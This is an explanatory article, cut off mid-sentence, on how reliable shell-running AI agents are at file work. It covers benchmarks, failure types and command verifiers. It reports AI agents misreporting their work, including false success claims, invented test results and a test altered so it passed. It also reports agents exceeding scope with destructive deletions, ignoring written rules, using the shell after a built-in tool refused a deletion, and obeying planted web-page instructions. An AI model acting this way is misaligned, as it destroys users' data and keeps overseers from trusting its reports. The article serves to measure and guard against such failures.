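# How reliable are AI agents that run shell commands and change files, and how can their work be checked?

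## What happens when an agent is asked to work on files, and what counts as success?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking an action, reading the result and choosing the next action. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI work on the user's own computer, mostly through the command line, where instructions and answers are both plain text. Software developers were the first to adopt them, but they can also sort, rename, convert, merge or delete ordinary files for anyone. The survey *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. The terminal is the channel for text going in and out, the shell is the program that interprets commands, and a command-line tool is a program that the shell starts, such as `mv`, which moves files.

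These agents are only a few years old. OpenAI's 2023 code interpreter ran only Python, and *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) contrasts this limit with the company's newer shell tool. Tests from 2023 were also narrow. *TerminalWorld* (2026) lists InterCode (2023) among the benchmarks for isolated command-line skills. In 2025, Claude Code and Codex CLI gave the model a full shell on the user's own machine.

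### One request, from prompt to final message

For example, a user might have a folder of twelve monthly CSV files, `2025-01.csv` to `2025-12.csv`. CSV is a plain-text table format with one row per line and commas between the values. Each file has a header line and 5,000 rows of data. The user asks an agent to merge the files into one, `merged.csv`, and move the originals into a folder called `archive`.

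The request goes first to the harness, the program around the model. The harness adds its standing instructions, a description of each available tool and any earlier conversation, and sends all of it to the model. The model replies with either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run `ls -l`". The model "only proposes a tool call", as Xu and colleagues put it, and cannot execute one. The harness may ask the user for permission before it passes the command to a shell, waits for it to end and collects the output. Normal output and error messages then go back to the model together, and the harness can flag the call as failed, according to Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a reference page for developers who build their own harness. The model chooses its next step from the conversation, which now includes the tool call and its result.

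For the twelve files, a run might take five calls. The agent lists the folder, prints the first lines of a few files, and runs a short Python script that writes `merged.csv`. It then creates `archive` and moves the originals there in one call, and counts the lines of the result in another. Finally, it writes something like "I merged the twelve files and archived the originals." The loop then stops because the reply contains no tool call. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the closing message as a signal that the turn is over, and notes that the main output is often the files on the user's machine. The basic loop doesn't compare the message with the files.

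A program that runs an agent unattended can misread the ending in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a run is labelled `success` when the model "finished the task normally" rather than hitting a limit on steps or cost. The label records how the loop ended, so it would be `success` for the twelve files even if `merged.csv` were empty.

The model knows the folder only through the text returned to it, and that text can be incomplete. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code reads back at most 30,000 characters of a command's output by default. For a long result, the model receives a preview and the path of a file with the rest. OpenAI's hosted shell keeps the beginning and end of long output and marks the gap. An agent that prints `merged.csv` will therefore see only a small part of its 60,000 rows.

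Besides the text, a program returns an exit status when it ends, which is a number from 0 to 255. GNU's *Exit Status*, a page of the Bash shell manual, defines zero as success "for the shell's purposes" and any other number as failure. Some failures have fixed codes, such as 127 when the shell cannot find a command and 128 plus the signal number when a fatal signal stops one. Some programs depart from this convention. GNU's *Exit status*, which covers the standard file utilities, lists `sort`, `ls` and `test` among the exceptions with their own codes.

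The harness determines what information the model receives about a command's exit status. Claude Code treats status 1 from `diff` as a valid result, since `diff` returns 1 when two files differ, but treats status 1 from `cmp` as a failure, although `cmp` returns it for the same reason. If an agent compares an archived file with a backup and they differ, it gets a normal result from `diff` but an error from `cmp`. The sample harness code on Anthropic's developer page returns only the text output, so the model can't distinguish a command that fails without printing anything from one that succeeds without printing anything.

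### Built-in tools and the shell tool

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compares six major harnesses and distinguishes two routes from an agent to the user's files. One is a set of built-in tools for reading, writing, searching and editing. The harness's own code carries out these operations, so it can check each path against a rule and block the operation. These tools can be strict. Claude Code's Edit tool, for example, takes an old passage and a new one. The old passage must match the text in the file exactly, including spaces, and must occur only once unless the model asks to replace every occurrence. Otherwise the tool changes nothing and returns an error explaining why.

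The other route is the shell tool, which passes a line of text to the shell, which can start any program with the user's own permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent can run this way as "Any command you could run". The harness receives the command before it runs and the output afterwards, but it does not carry out the file operations itself, and the rules for built-in tools do not apply to them. The text of a command such as `python merge.py` does not show which files the script will open, overwrite or delete. Harnesses therefore filter commands by their text and use sandboxes to limit which files a command can reach.

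Claude Code has to use shell commands for most of the work on the twelve files. It has no built-in tool for moving a file, and merging the files with the Read and Write tools would require the model to reproduce 60,000 rows token by token. A script can merge them in a second. In Claude Code's manual permission mode, the agent asks before editing files or running shell commands. In the mode that accepts edits, it runs `mkdir` and `mv` without asking, so it could archive all twelve originals before the user has looked at anything.

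### The end state as the measure

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. An agent may write that it has booked a flight; the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For file work the corresponding measure is the end state, meaning the files and their contents as they stand when the agent stops. A postcondition is a statement about the end state that must be true if the agent did the task. The merge has four:

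1. `merged.csv` contains one header line and 60,000 rows of data.
2. Each row of the originals occurs in `merged.csv` exactly once, and no other row occurs there.
3. `archive` contains twelve files, each identical byte for byte to the original of the same name, and the originals no longer lie in their old place.
4. Nothing else has changed.

The second condition has to account for repeats, because two months might contain identical rows. Let R₁ to R₁₂ be the collections of rows in the twelve files, with repeats counted, and M the collection of rows in `merged.csv`. The condition is then M = R₁ ⊎ R₂ ⊎ … ⊎ R₁₂, where ⊎ pools the collections and keeps every repeat. A total of 60,000 rows is necessary but not sufficient to meet this condition. A script that reads February twice and skips March also produces 60,000 rows, but 5,000 of them are wrong and another 5,000 are missing.

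The third condition refers to files as they were before the agent started. Once the agent has moved or rewritten them, the user can confirm that they are intact only by comparing them with an earlier copy or a stored fingerprint of their contents. The fourth condition rules out side effects, which are changes to files that the task did not call for. Side effects range from a leftover `merge.py` in the folder, which hardly matters, to an altered file elsewhere on the disk, which the user may not find for months.

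People can make mistakes when they write postconditions. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the user a better result than the expected answer. Anthropic also describes tests that look for a script at a particular path when the task never mentions that path. The four conditions above don't specify the order of the rows, so a user who needs January before February would need to add that condition to the request.

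### Clean failures, silent failures, false returns and false successes

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) specifies the correct effect of an action before anything runs, then compares it with the actual effect. An action succeeds if the two match. A clean failure is an action that is refused or fails with a visible error, so the agent can try again. A silent failure is an action that has the wrong effect but raises no error.

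The archiving step can produce either one. A clean failure occurs, for example, if the agent runs `mv 2025-*.csv archive/` without first creating the folder. The command stops with a message that no such directory exists, moves nothing and returns a non-zero status. The model reads the message, creates the folder and repeats the command, which takes one extra step.

Now suppose the agent moves the files one at a time, and leaves off the final slash:

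`for f in 2025-*.csv; do mv "$f" archive; done`

If there is no folder called `archive`, the first pass of the loop renames the January file to `archive`. Each later pass gives the next month's file the same name and overwrites the previous one. The loop prints nothing and ends with status 0. Only one file is left, called `archive`, which contains December's rows, and the other eleven originals are gone. If the merge ran first and succeeded, the rows survive in `merged.csv`, but the third postcondition can't be met without a backup. Althoubi argues that whether an error is loud or silent depends on how the agent expresses the action. The slash supports this, because it requires the destination to be a folder, which `mv` can check.

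Each `mv` in that loop ran as written. A false return is a different fault, in which a command ends with exit status 0 without having done what the agent requested. The term comes from *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied commands that prompt the user before they act. Suppose the agent copies the twelve files to `archive` and then runs `rm -i 2025-*.csv` to remove the originals. The `-i` option makes `rm` prompt for confirmation. Most harnesses close the program's input, so `rm` reads an end-of-file mark instead of an answer, deletes nothing and returns 0. This can happen even if the agent doesn't type `-i`, because Claude Code applies the user's shell aliases and some users have set `rm` to mean `rm -i` as a precaution.

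The skipped deletion doesn't fit neatly into Althoubi's scheme. It had no effect, like a clean failure, but the agent got no signal, which is the dangerous part of a silent failure. This is a good reason to keep the extra term.

False success concerns the agent's claim about the whole task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) defines it as a mismatch between the claim of completion and the state of the environment, and contrasts it with honest failure, where the agent admits that it could not finish. False successes made up between 3% and 76% of the failures examined, depending on the setting. It would be a false success if the agent wrote "all twelve originals are now in the archive" after the loop above. A false return need not lead to a false success, since an agent that lists the folder after `rm -i` will see the originals still there and can remove them. A false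 success can also occur without a false return. The command `cat 2025-*.csv > merged.csv` joins the twelve files exactly as asked but leaves eleven stray header lines among the data, so an agent that then reports a clean merge is wrong.

### Where the accounts diverge

Yang and colleagues distinguish three views of a tool call: what the process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. What the user meant is a fourth, and the other three can agree with each other without matching it. In one of the 290 public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. A deletion like that can return 0 and remove the files, and the agent can describe it accurately, but the user has still lost data they wanted to keep.

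A command's return status doesn't always show whether the files are in the state the agent wanted. The skipped `rm -i` returns success even though it didn't do the work, and `mkdir archive` returns failure when the folder the agent wanted already exists.

Finally, what an agent says it did may not match what happened. In another of the reports, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after it had erased a file. Yang and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a database script prompts for confirmation, but its input is closed, so it takes the default and drops the database. The script returns 0, the code for success, and the agent tells the user that the rows "are still present".

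An agent's message that agrees with the exit status is weak evidence that the work is right, because the model writes the message from the commands' output. Terminal-Bench's *An evaluation framework and benchmark for agents in the terminal* describes an early agent that had to fit two peaks in a light spectrum. The file gave wavelengths, but the agent assumed they were wavenumbers, a different unit. The fitting program ran without trouble but produced nonsense, including peaks of negative height. The agent wrote that it was doing a sanity check but did not notice the problem.

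## How often do agents get routine file and data tasks right?

The simplest request is a single operation on one file or folder. Zhong and colleagues gave four agents 112 such requests, which paired each of 18 operations with five to seven kinds of path. The operations included appending to a file, moving a folder and deleting every file that matches a pattern. Some paths stayed inside the project folder, where the agent started, some led outside it, and others went through a symbolic link, which is a folder entry that points to a file or folder elsewhere.

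A driver program started each agent in a fresh folder, typed the request and approved every permission it requested. The agent had three minutes. A checker then compared the files, including their contents and permissions, with the expected end state. The researchers told the agents to use shell commands so differences between built-in tools would not distort the comparison. The last column below shows the average number of times per task that a user would have had to step in.

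| Agent | Model | Inside project | Outside project | Through a link | All 112 tasks | User interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.45 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 95% | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex 0.101.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI 0.0.411 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 86% | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI 0.29.0 | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 92% | 55% | 63% | 75% | 2.2 |

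Claude Code failed two of the 112 tasks and Gemini CLI failed 28. In most of Gemini CLI's failures, the harness blocked a path outside the project folder, so the low score is weak evidence about the model. Gemini CLI also kept retrying the blocked paths and averaged 2.9 tool calls per task, compared with one for Claude Code. Codex averaged 1.8 calls because it first runs each command in a sandbox and, if the sandbox blocks it, asks the user and runs it again outside. Claude Code and Copilot ran the same model and scored within three tasks of each other, a difference too small to rank the two harnesses.

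### How Terminal-Bench scores longer work

Most requests take more than one operation. The best-known test of longer work in a terminal is Terminal-Bench. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes each of its tasks as a timed exam. A task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated system with its own files and software), a known correct solution, grading code, and limits on time, memory and processors. After the agent stops, the grading code tests the end state, and the agent's closing message doesn't count towards the score.

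In the runs behind Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a model gets credit for a task only if it passes every test. One task is to train a text classifier on Yelp reviews and save it at a given path. The file must be smaller than 150 MB, and the classifier must reach an accuracy of 0.62 on reviews the agent has not seen. Under the same rule, if the merge of twelve monthly files produced a `merged.csv` with 60,000 correct rows and one stray header line, it would score zero, the same as an empty file.

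Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has run its grading code in a separate container. The harness copies the agent's output files there after the run. According to Terminal-Bench, this blocks many ways of cheating and lets the organisers regrade old runs when they correct a test.

The first version of Terminal-Bench appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks. Version 2.0 followed in November with 89 harder ones. Merrill, Shaw and colleagues (2026) reported in *Terminal-Bench* that leading models and agents scored below 65% on version 2.0. The best agents now pass about nine tasks in ten on version 2.1, a corrected edition. The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page ranks GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI first, with 87.4%. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, based on the firm's own runs, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 91.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 89.9%.

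Scores on Terminal-Bench were bunched near the top, so its organisers made version 3.0 much harder. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code fell from 83.8% on version 2.1 to 33.8% on version 3.0, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%. Claude Opus 5 has since reached 42.7%, the best score on version 3.0. In August 2026, the organisers replaced it with version 4.0, for which they removed eight of the 74 tasks, fixed 19 and gave agents eight hours per task. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on version 4.0 with 64.8%. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks but updated grading code. Snorkel AI lists an entry called Copilot Fusion first on that version with 71.2%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 with 65.8% each.

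The fifty-point drop for the same agent shows how much a pass rate depends on the choice of tasks. In version 3.0, agents have to produce things like circuit designs, formal proofs, music scores and disk images, along with some CSV and Excel files. People rarely need most of these for routine file work such as tidying a folder.

Scores also depend on how the agent is set up. GPT-5.5 in Codex scores 83.2% on the leaderboard that Snorkel AI publishes but only 57.3% in Vals AI's runs of the same 89 tasks. With Terminus 2, a plain harness that the Terminal-Bench team built as a neutral baseline, the model scores 78.0% on Snorkel AI's leaderboard and 76.4% in Vals AI's runs. So most of the 26-point gap probably comes from how each party configured Codex, perhaps the reasoning effort or the time limits.

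### What an audit of the tests changed

Faulty tasks in the benchmark caused some of the failures on version 2.0. Within months of its release, users had filed more than 50 reports of such tasks. Buchanan and colleagues then audited the benchmark and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They combined the user reports with logs of past runs, had AI auditors examine each task, and reran the known correct solutions. Human maintainers made the final decisions, which was necessary because only 20 of the 35 tasks that the AI auditors flagged were among those repaired.

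In 16 of the 28, the instruction and the tests disagreed. The task `query-optimize` had two such faults. Its tests expected the Spark dialect of the database language SQL, while the instruction specified PostgreSQL (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention. A user may well want an agent to avoid such side effects, but an agent that changed the file would have done what the instruction asked.

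Twelve tasks had broken because something outside them changed, such as a software package or a website. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) had already described this problem in the first version, where a solution to a download task could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. Eight tasks had limits on memory, disk space or time that were too tight, sometimes even for the known correct solution. Some tasks had more than one kind of defect.

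Repairing the tasks raised most scores. Among the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions, Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%. The ranking barely changed. Its correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, and no agent moved more than three places. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from 15% or less to over 50%, because the old tests had often rejected valid solutions. A few repairs instead removed credit for solutions that should not have passed.

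On version 2.1, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out, from 18% of failures for Gemini CLI to 68% for Claude Code. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, a 20-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2 on GPT-5.4 mostly closed. A user who can wait would therefore see more tasks finished than the standard score suggests. Agents still failed some tasks at the largest time allowance, even though few runs hit the limit except with the smallest models.

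### Tasks closer to everyday work

*How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) uses tasks that look much more like ordinary office chores. In one, the agent creates two empty files in a folder that does not exist yet. In others, it copies particular lines from a long text file, or counts the customers in a CSV file and calculates their average age without rounding. A harder version has four CSV files and six questions. In another, the agent has to find which one of four files contains the relevant data.

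The KAMI benchmark changes the file names and data on every run and tests each model about 240 times on each scenario. The three models that Roig studied ranged in overall accuracy from 58.5% for Granite 4 Small to 92.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. These were open models from 2025, running without extended reasoning and limited to 20 turns with one tool call per turn. Current agents should do better, but the strongest of the three still failed about one run in thirteen on jobs that a careful office worker would find easy.

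*TerminalWorld* tests agents on tasks taken from real terminal sessions. Its researchers collected 80,870 public recordings and rebuilt 1,530 of them as tasks with automatic tests. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of eight models on 200 tasks that the researchers checked by hand, with a score of 62.5%. The average was 87.5% for setting up software environments but only 39.1% for scripting and automation, probably the category nearest to file work. In 55.3% of the failed runs, the agent never tried a specialised tool that the reference solution used. One agent spent 56 rounds assembling a DjVu document by hand, although the programs for making one were already installed.

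These 200 tasks are harder than an average session because the researchers favoured long command sequences and specialised tools. They also discarded recordings that contained destructive commands such as `rm -rf *`, so the results are a poor guide to how safely agents delete files. Scores on *TerminalWorld* correlated only weakly with those on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (r = 0.20), which the researchers take as a sign that the two measure different abilities. But the correlation is based on only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible.

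Spreadsheet work can be much harder than the CSV questions in KAMI. MBABench 2.0 has 101 expert-written tasks in which an agent builds a financial model in a spreadsheet. According to Snorkel AI, OpenAI's Astra in Codex leads with 15.8%, or 16 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code passes 7.9%. Astra also passes 7.9% in ChatGPT, half its score in Codex. Building a financial model means choosing assumptions and linking formulas across sheets, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail to sort a table or add up a column.

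Merging twelve CSV files is between the single operations Zhong and colleagues tested and the four-file questions in KAMI in difficulty. A success rate above 90% is a reasonable guess for a current agent if the files are consistent and the request is clear.

### One success and five in a row

A success rate in the nineties can mean quite different things for someone who repeats a job every month, because leaderboards usually report the average chance that a single run succeeds. Terminal-Bench's submission command runs every task five times, and Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page describes the scores as generally averages over such repeated runs.

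Two other measures use the same runs. One, called pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. The other, often written pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a single run of a task succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, then:

- at least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- all k runs succeed with probability pᵏ

If an agent has a 90% chance of getting a task right on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.999%, and the chance that all five succeed is 59%. The first figure suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, while the second is the relevant one for a monthly merge that nobody inspects, because every run has to be right.

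The average also doesn't show whether an agent fails at the same tasks each time. Suppose one agent always succeeds at nine tasks out of ten and always fails at the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. Both average 90%, but over five runs the first agent succeeds every time at 90% of the tasks, while the second is expected to do so at only 59%. The first agent's user soon learns which task to avoid, whereas the second agent's failures are hard to predict.

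Real agents seem to lie somewhere between the two. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran each model three times on 21 programming tasks for the web framework Ruby on Rails. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 58 of its 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 tasks at least once. The one unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures. The other two failures were on one or two tasks, so the model passed 18 or 19 tasks all three times. If it had had an equal 92% chance of passing every run, it would have been expected to pass only about 16 tasks all three times. The sample is small, but failures appear to concentrate in particular tasks.

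Terminal-Bench used a strict form of the second measure when it revised version 3.0. It treated a task as too easy if every class of model in every family of the latest generation solved it in all five attempts. It removed only two of the 74 tasks for this reason. Because the weaker models in each family also had to pass, the strongest may well be that consistent on many more tasks.

### Fifty steps in one job

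The same arithmetic applies within a single run. If a job has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 50-step job therefore succeeds only 60.5% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and 95.1% of the time if each step is 99.9% reliable.

A test the size of Zhong and colleagues' can't reliably tell these two rates apart. An agent that fails one operation in a hundred still has a 32% chance of a perfect score on 112 tasks. Supporting a success rate of at least 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 operations without a failure. Codex's perfect score therefore suggests that it would probably move a single file correctly, but doesn't establish how likely it is to complete fifty such operations without a failure.

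The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which is a simplification. If each of 50 steps has a 99% chance of success but the steps can affect one another, the chance that all succeed can lie anywhere between 50% and 99%. It is 50% if no run ever contains more than one failure, because the fifty 1% risks then add up, and 99% if the steps always fail together. Failures with a shared cause push the result towards the higher figure. Gemini CLI completed 92% of the tasks inside the project folder and 55% of those outside it, so fifty operations outside the folder would tend to run into the same block. Similarly, an agent that misreads the date format in January's file will probably misread it in all twelve monthly files. Runs without errors are then more common than the formula predicts, but a failed run does more damage because more of its steps go wrong.

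It also isn't obvious what to count as a step. An agent can rename 50 files one by one, making 50 decisions, or write a loop that applies one decision to all of them. The loop gives it fewer chances to make a mistake, but a mistake in the renaming pattern affects every file.

Agents also recover from errors. If a step goes wrong with probability f and the agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the effective success rate per step is 1 − f(1 − r). With f at 1%, an agent that repairs half its errors completes 50 steps 77.8% of the time. One that repairs 90% of them does so 95.1% of the time, because its effective success rate per step is 99.9%. In Roig's task with the missing folder, an agent can recover after a clean failure, and the run still counts as a success. In the harder version, with more folders and files, too many failed calls can use up the 20 turns before the agent finishes.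 After a silent failure, such as the `mv` loop that overwrote eleven monthly files, the agent has no error to react to.

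## How do commands go wrong, and what can be caught before they run?

Pass rates measure how often agents fail, but not how much harm each failure does. A clean failure may add only one extra step, while a misdirected deletion can destroy the only copy of someone's files. Most public evidence about the harmful failures comes from the people affected. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where developers share code and report bugs. The others came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a US catalogue of security flaws. Claude Code was involved in 97 reports, Codex in 61 and eleven other harnesses in the remaining 132. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

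The researchers sorted 290 reports into 158 incidents, in which an agent did confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated harm. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its labels. Their percentages for harm cover only the incidents and exploits where the relevant fact is known, while their counts of causes cover all 290 reports.

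### Harm and causes in the public reports

Unwanted writes, such as emptying a file or replacing its contents with a placeholder, made up 44% of the harmful operations. Deletions made up 39% and leaks of secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder to system files, the user's other files, or passwords and keys. One agent trying to fix a missing header file removed the whole set of programming tools that the file belonged to.

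The loss was permanent in 40% of the reports (total in 23% and partial in 17%). Users could easily reverse the damage in 31%, often with Git, a program that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. In the remaining 29%, recovery took considerable work, such as restoring a backup. In 68% of the reports, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened. It recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps.

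The table lists the main causes. One report can have several, so the counts add up to more than 290.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model: wrong goal | 76 | An agent changed a test so that it passed, instead of fixing the program |
| Model: wrong scope | 50 | Told to delete only files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| Model: incorrect tool use | 27 | Faulty quotation marks made one command wipe a whole drive |
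| Model: unfollowed instructions | 56 | An agent discarded three days of saved work despite a written rule against the command it used |
| Model: instructions planted by an attacker | 21 | An agent obeyed text hidden in a web page |
| Harness: guardrail failure | 147 | An agent used the shell to delete a file after the built-in tool had refused |
| Harness: rigid policy | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to clear duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project |
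| User: automatic approval | 80 | The user had switched off all approval prompts |
| User: uninformative prompt | 31 | The prompt showed the name of a script but not what the script would do |

An agent that has the wrong goal or goes beyond its task can do damage using only valid commands. These two causes are much more common than incorrect tool use, which limits what checking the command itself can achieve.

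Written rules don't solve the problem either. In 38 of the 56 reports of unfollowed instructions, the model ignored a rule that was still in its context. One agent wrote that it concentrates on the problem and forgets to check the rules. In 28 reports, including some of the same 38, the harness had dropped the rule while condensing a long conversation to make room. A better model would not help in those cases, because it would not receive the rule either.

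Public reports show what kinds of failure occur, but not how often, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing went wrong. People are also more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a misplaced file. Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect its popularity or its busy public bug tracker. The study found that 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but the true share is probably lower, since someone who never notices a missing file has nothing to report. The harness contributed to 218 reports and the model to 168, but this ranking needs care because the counts include the 83 weaknesses, many of which concern a faulty guardrail rather than lost files.

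### A tilde that the shell expanded

In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's documents, settings and most other personal files. On macOS and Linux, a tilde at the start of a word is shorthand for that folder. The shell replaces it with the full path before it starts the program. If the user is Anna, on a Mac, the command

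`rm -rf ~`

becomes `rm -rf /Users/anna`. The program `rm` receives only the full path, so it cannot know that anyone typed a tilde. The option `-r` tells it to delete folders with everything in them, and `-f` tells it not to ask for confirmation.

A file or folder can still have a tilde as its actual name, because many programs don't treat the character as shorthand. A Python script that runs `os.makedirs("~/archive")` creates a folder called `~` inside the current folder, with `archive` inside it. In a second report, an agent had created the `~` directory itself. An agent that later lists the folder and finds this stray item is right to delete it, but wrong to copy the name straight into a command, where the shell reads it as the home directory. Writing `./~`, which means "the item called `~` in this folder", or putting the tilde in quotation marks would have avoided the loss.

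A different slip deleted most of a user's Mac in December 2025. Willison (2025) quotes the command:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

According to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, the user had asked Claude Code to clean up an old code repository, and the agent included the home directory in a list of four folders to delete. Unlike in the earlier case, there was no stray file to confuse with the home directory, and putting quotation marks around the other three names would not have protected it. Walker, a developer, says that the first half of the command looks fine, so someone who has already approved `rm` could easily miss the end.

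Agents have deleted home directories in other ways too. In August 2025, fegome90-cmd, in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, reported losing personal documents that were unrelated to the project and had no Time Machine backup. Such losses have continued with newer models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the home directory for a temporary backup. In another case, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the immediate cause was a "variable collision", in which one variable name serves two purposes.

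### Junctions that led into the live project

A junction in Windows looks like an ordinary folder, but opening it shows the contents of another folder. In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had followed junctions out of an old copy of a project and deleted the project itself. The developer's Reddit post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, and nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

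*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. The agent found that the existing script could not update the mirror in place, so it wrote a script to delete the old copy first. According to the developer's own analysis, that copy contained 614 junctions.

A script that deletes a folder usually works recursively, deleting each file and treating every subfolder the same way. When it reaches a junction, which points to another folder, it should remove the junction and leave that other folder alone. The agent's script instead left the junctions in place, followed them and deleted the files in the folders they pointed to.

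The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, but only 7,332 of those files belonged to the mirror. The other 48,218, or 87%, were live project files, deleted in 103 seconds. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message and admitted that it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

The deletions also reached `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the history could not be recovered and that the agent had completed most of its other tasks on the project successfully.

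Zhong and colleagues collected an older report of a similar loss, in which Claude Code followed junctions while removing spare working copies of a project and permanently deleted the user's Windows profile folders.

On Windows, a backslash before a closing quotation mark can also make a command delete the wrong files. The bug report *[Windows] Agent Shell* describes an agent in the code editor Cursor that tried to delete one folder and began deleting the whole drive. The agent had written the path in the form `"D:\path\folder\"`. The last backslash turned the closing quotation mark into an ordinary character, so the path didn't end where the agent intended. The command ran in quiet mode, which prints failures but not successful deletions. The agent saw a few errors about files in use and took them for a harmless clean-up problem, although they named paths outside the target folder.

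### Checking whether a command is valid

Some mistakes are visible in a command before it runs. The verifier that Althoubi built makes three checks:

1. Syntax: the shell parses the line without running it, which reveals errors such as a missing quotation mark.
2. Program: the verifier looks up whether the program exists on the machine.
3. Options: it compares each option in the command with those it can find in the program's help text and manual.

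If the checker can't extract any options from the help text, it skips the third check and lets the command through. It needs no language model and typically takes 2.55 milliseconds per command once it has read the help texts.

Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from tldr, a public collection of short usage examples. The rest were altered versions, 1,986 for each of four errors: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as a misspelt `--recursive`, and an invalid short option such as a wrong letter after a hyphen. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands but also flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

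The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands without flagging any valid ones. They found every case of broken syntax and every missing program, partly because the same two tests were used to sort commands into those groups. The option check caught 91.6% of invalid options and produced all 198 false alarms, each about a real option that the verifier did not find in the help text. Ignoring options in the most ambiguous form, a single hyphen followed by several characters, reduced false alarms from 10.0% to 7.0% without missing any more invalid commands.

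False alarms matter more in daily use than in this test, where four commands in five were invalid. If one command in a hundred were invalid in an agent's normal work, a verifier with the same error rates would correctly flag about 10 commands in every 1,000 and wrongly flag 99, so roughly nine alarms in ten would be false. Althoubi therefore recommends that the syntax and program checks block a command but that the option check only warn.

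Many of the errors that the verifier catches would also have been clean failures. The shell reports a missing program, and most programs reject an unknown option. In these cases, the agent saves one failed call. The benefit is larger when several commands share a line. Take the twelve monthly CSV files again, with a typing error in `mkdir`:

`mkdri archive; for f in 2025-*.csv; do mv "$f" archive; done`

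The shell runs the command after a semicolon even if the one before it failed. It would therefore report that `mkdri` does not exist and then run the loop without an archive folder, destroying eleven of the twelve originals. A verifier that looks up every program in the line before anything runs would reject the whole line and leave the files intact.

But `rm -rf ~` passes all three checks. Its syntax is correct, `rm` exists, and both options are real. The December 2025 command passes too. The junction deletion was done by a script, and checking the command that started the script would not have covered the faulty folder handling inside it. Althoubi states that the verifier tests whether a command can run as written, not whether it makes the right change.

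### Checking whether a command is risky

*CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is instead designed to recognise commands that are valid but dangerous. Asking a language model about every command is slow and can block a lot of ordinary work, so CARE uses fixed rules for most commands and sends only the doubtful ones to a model.

It first rewrites the command in a standard form, without running it. It then gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for the type of operation, the paths involved, any match with known dangerous patterns, and the structure of the line. The overall score is a weighted average:

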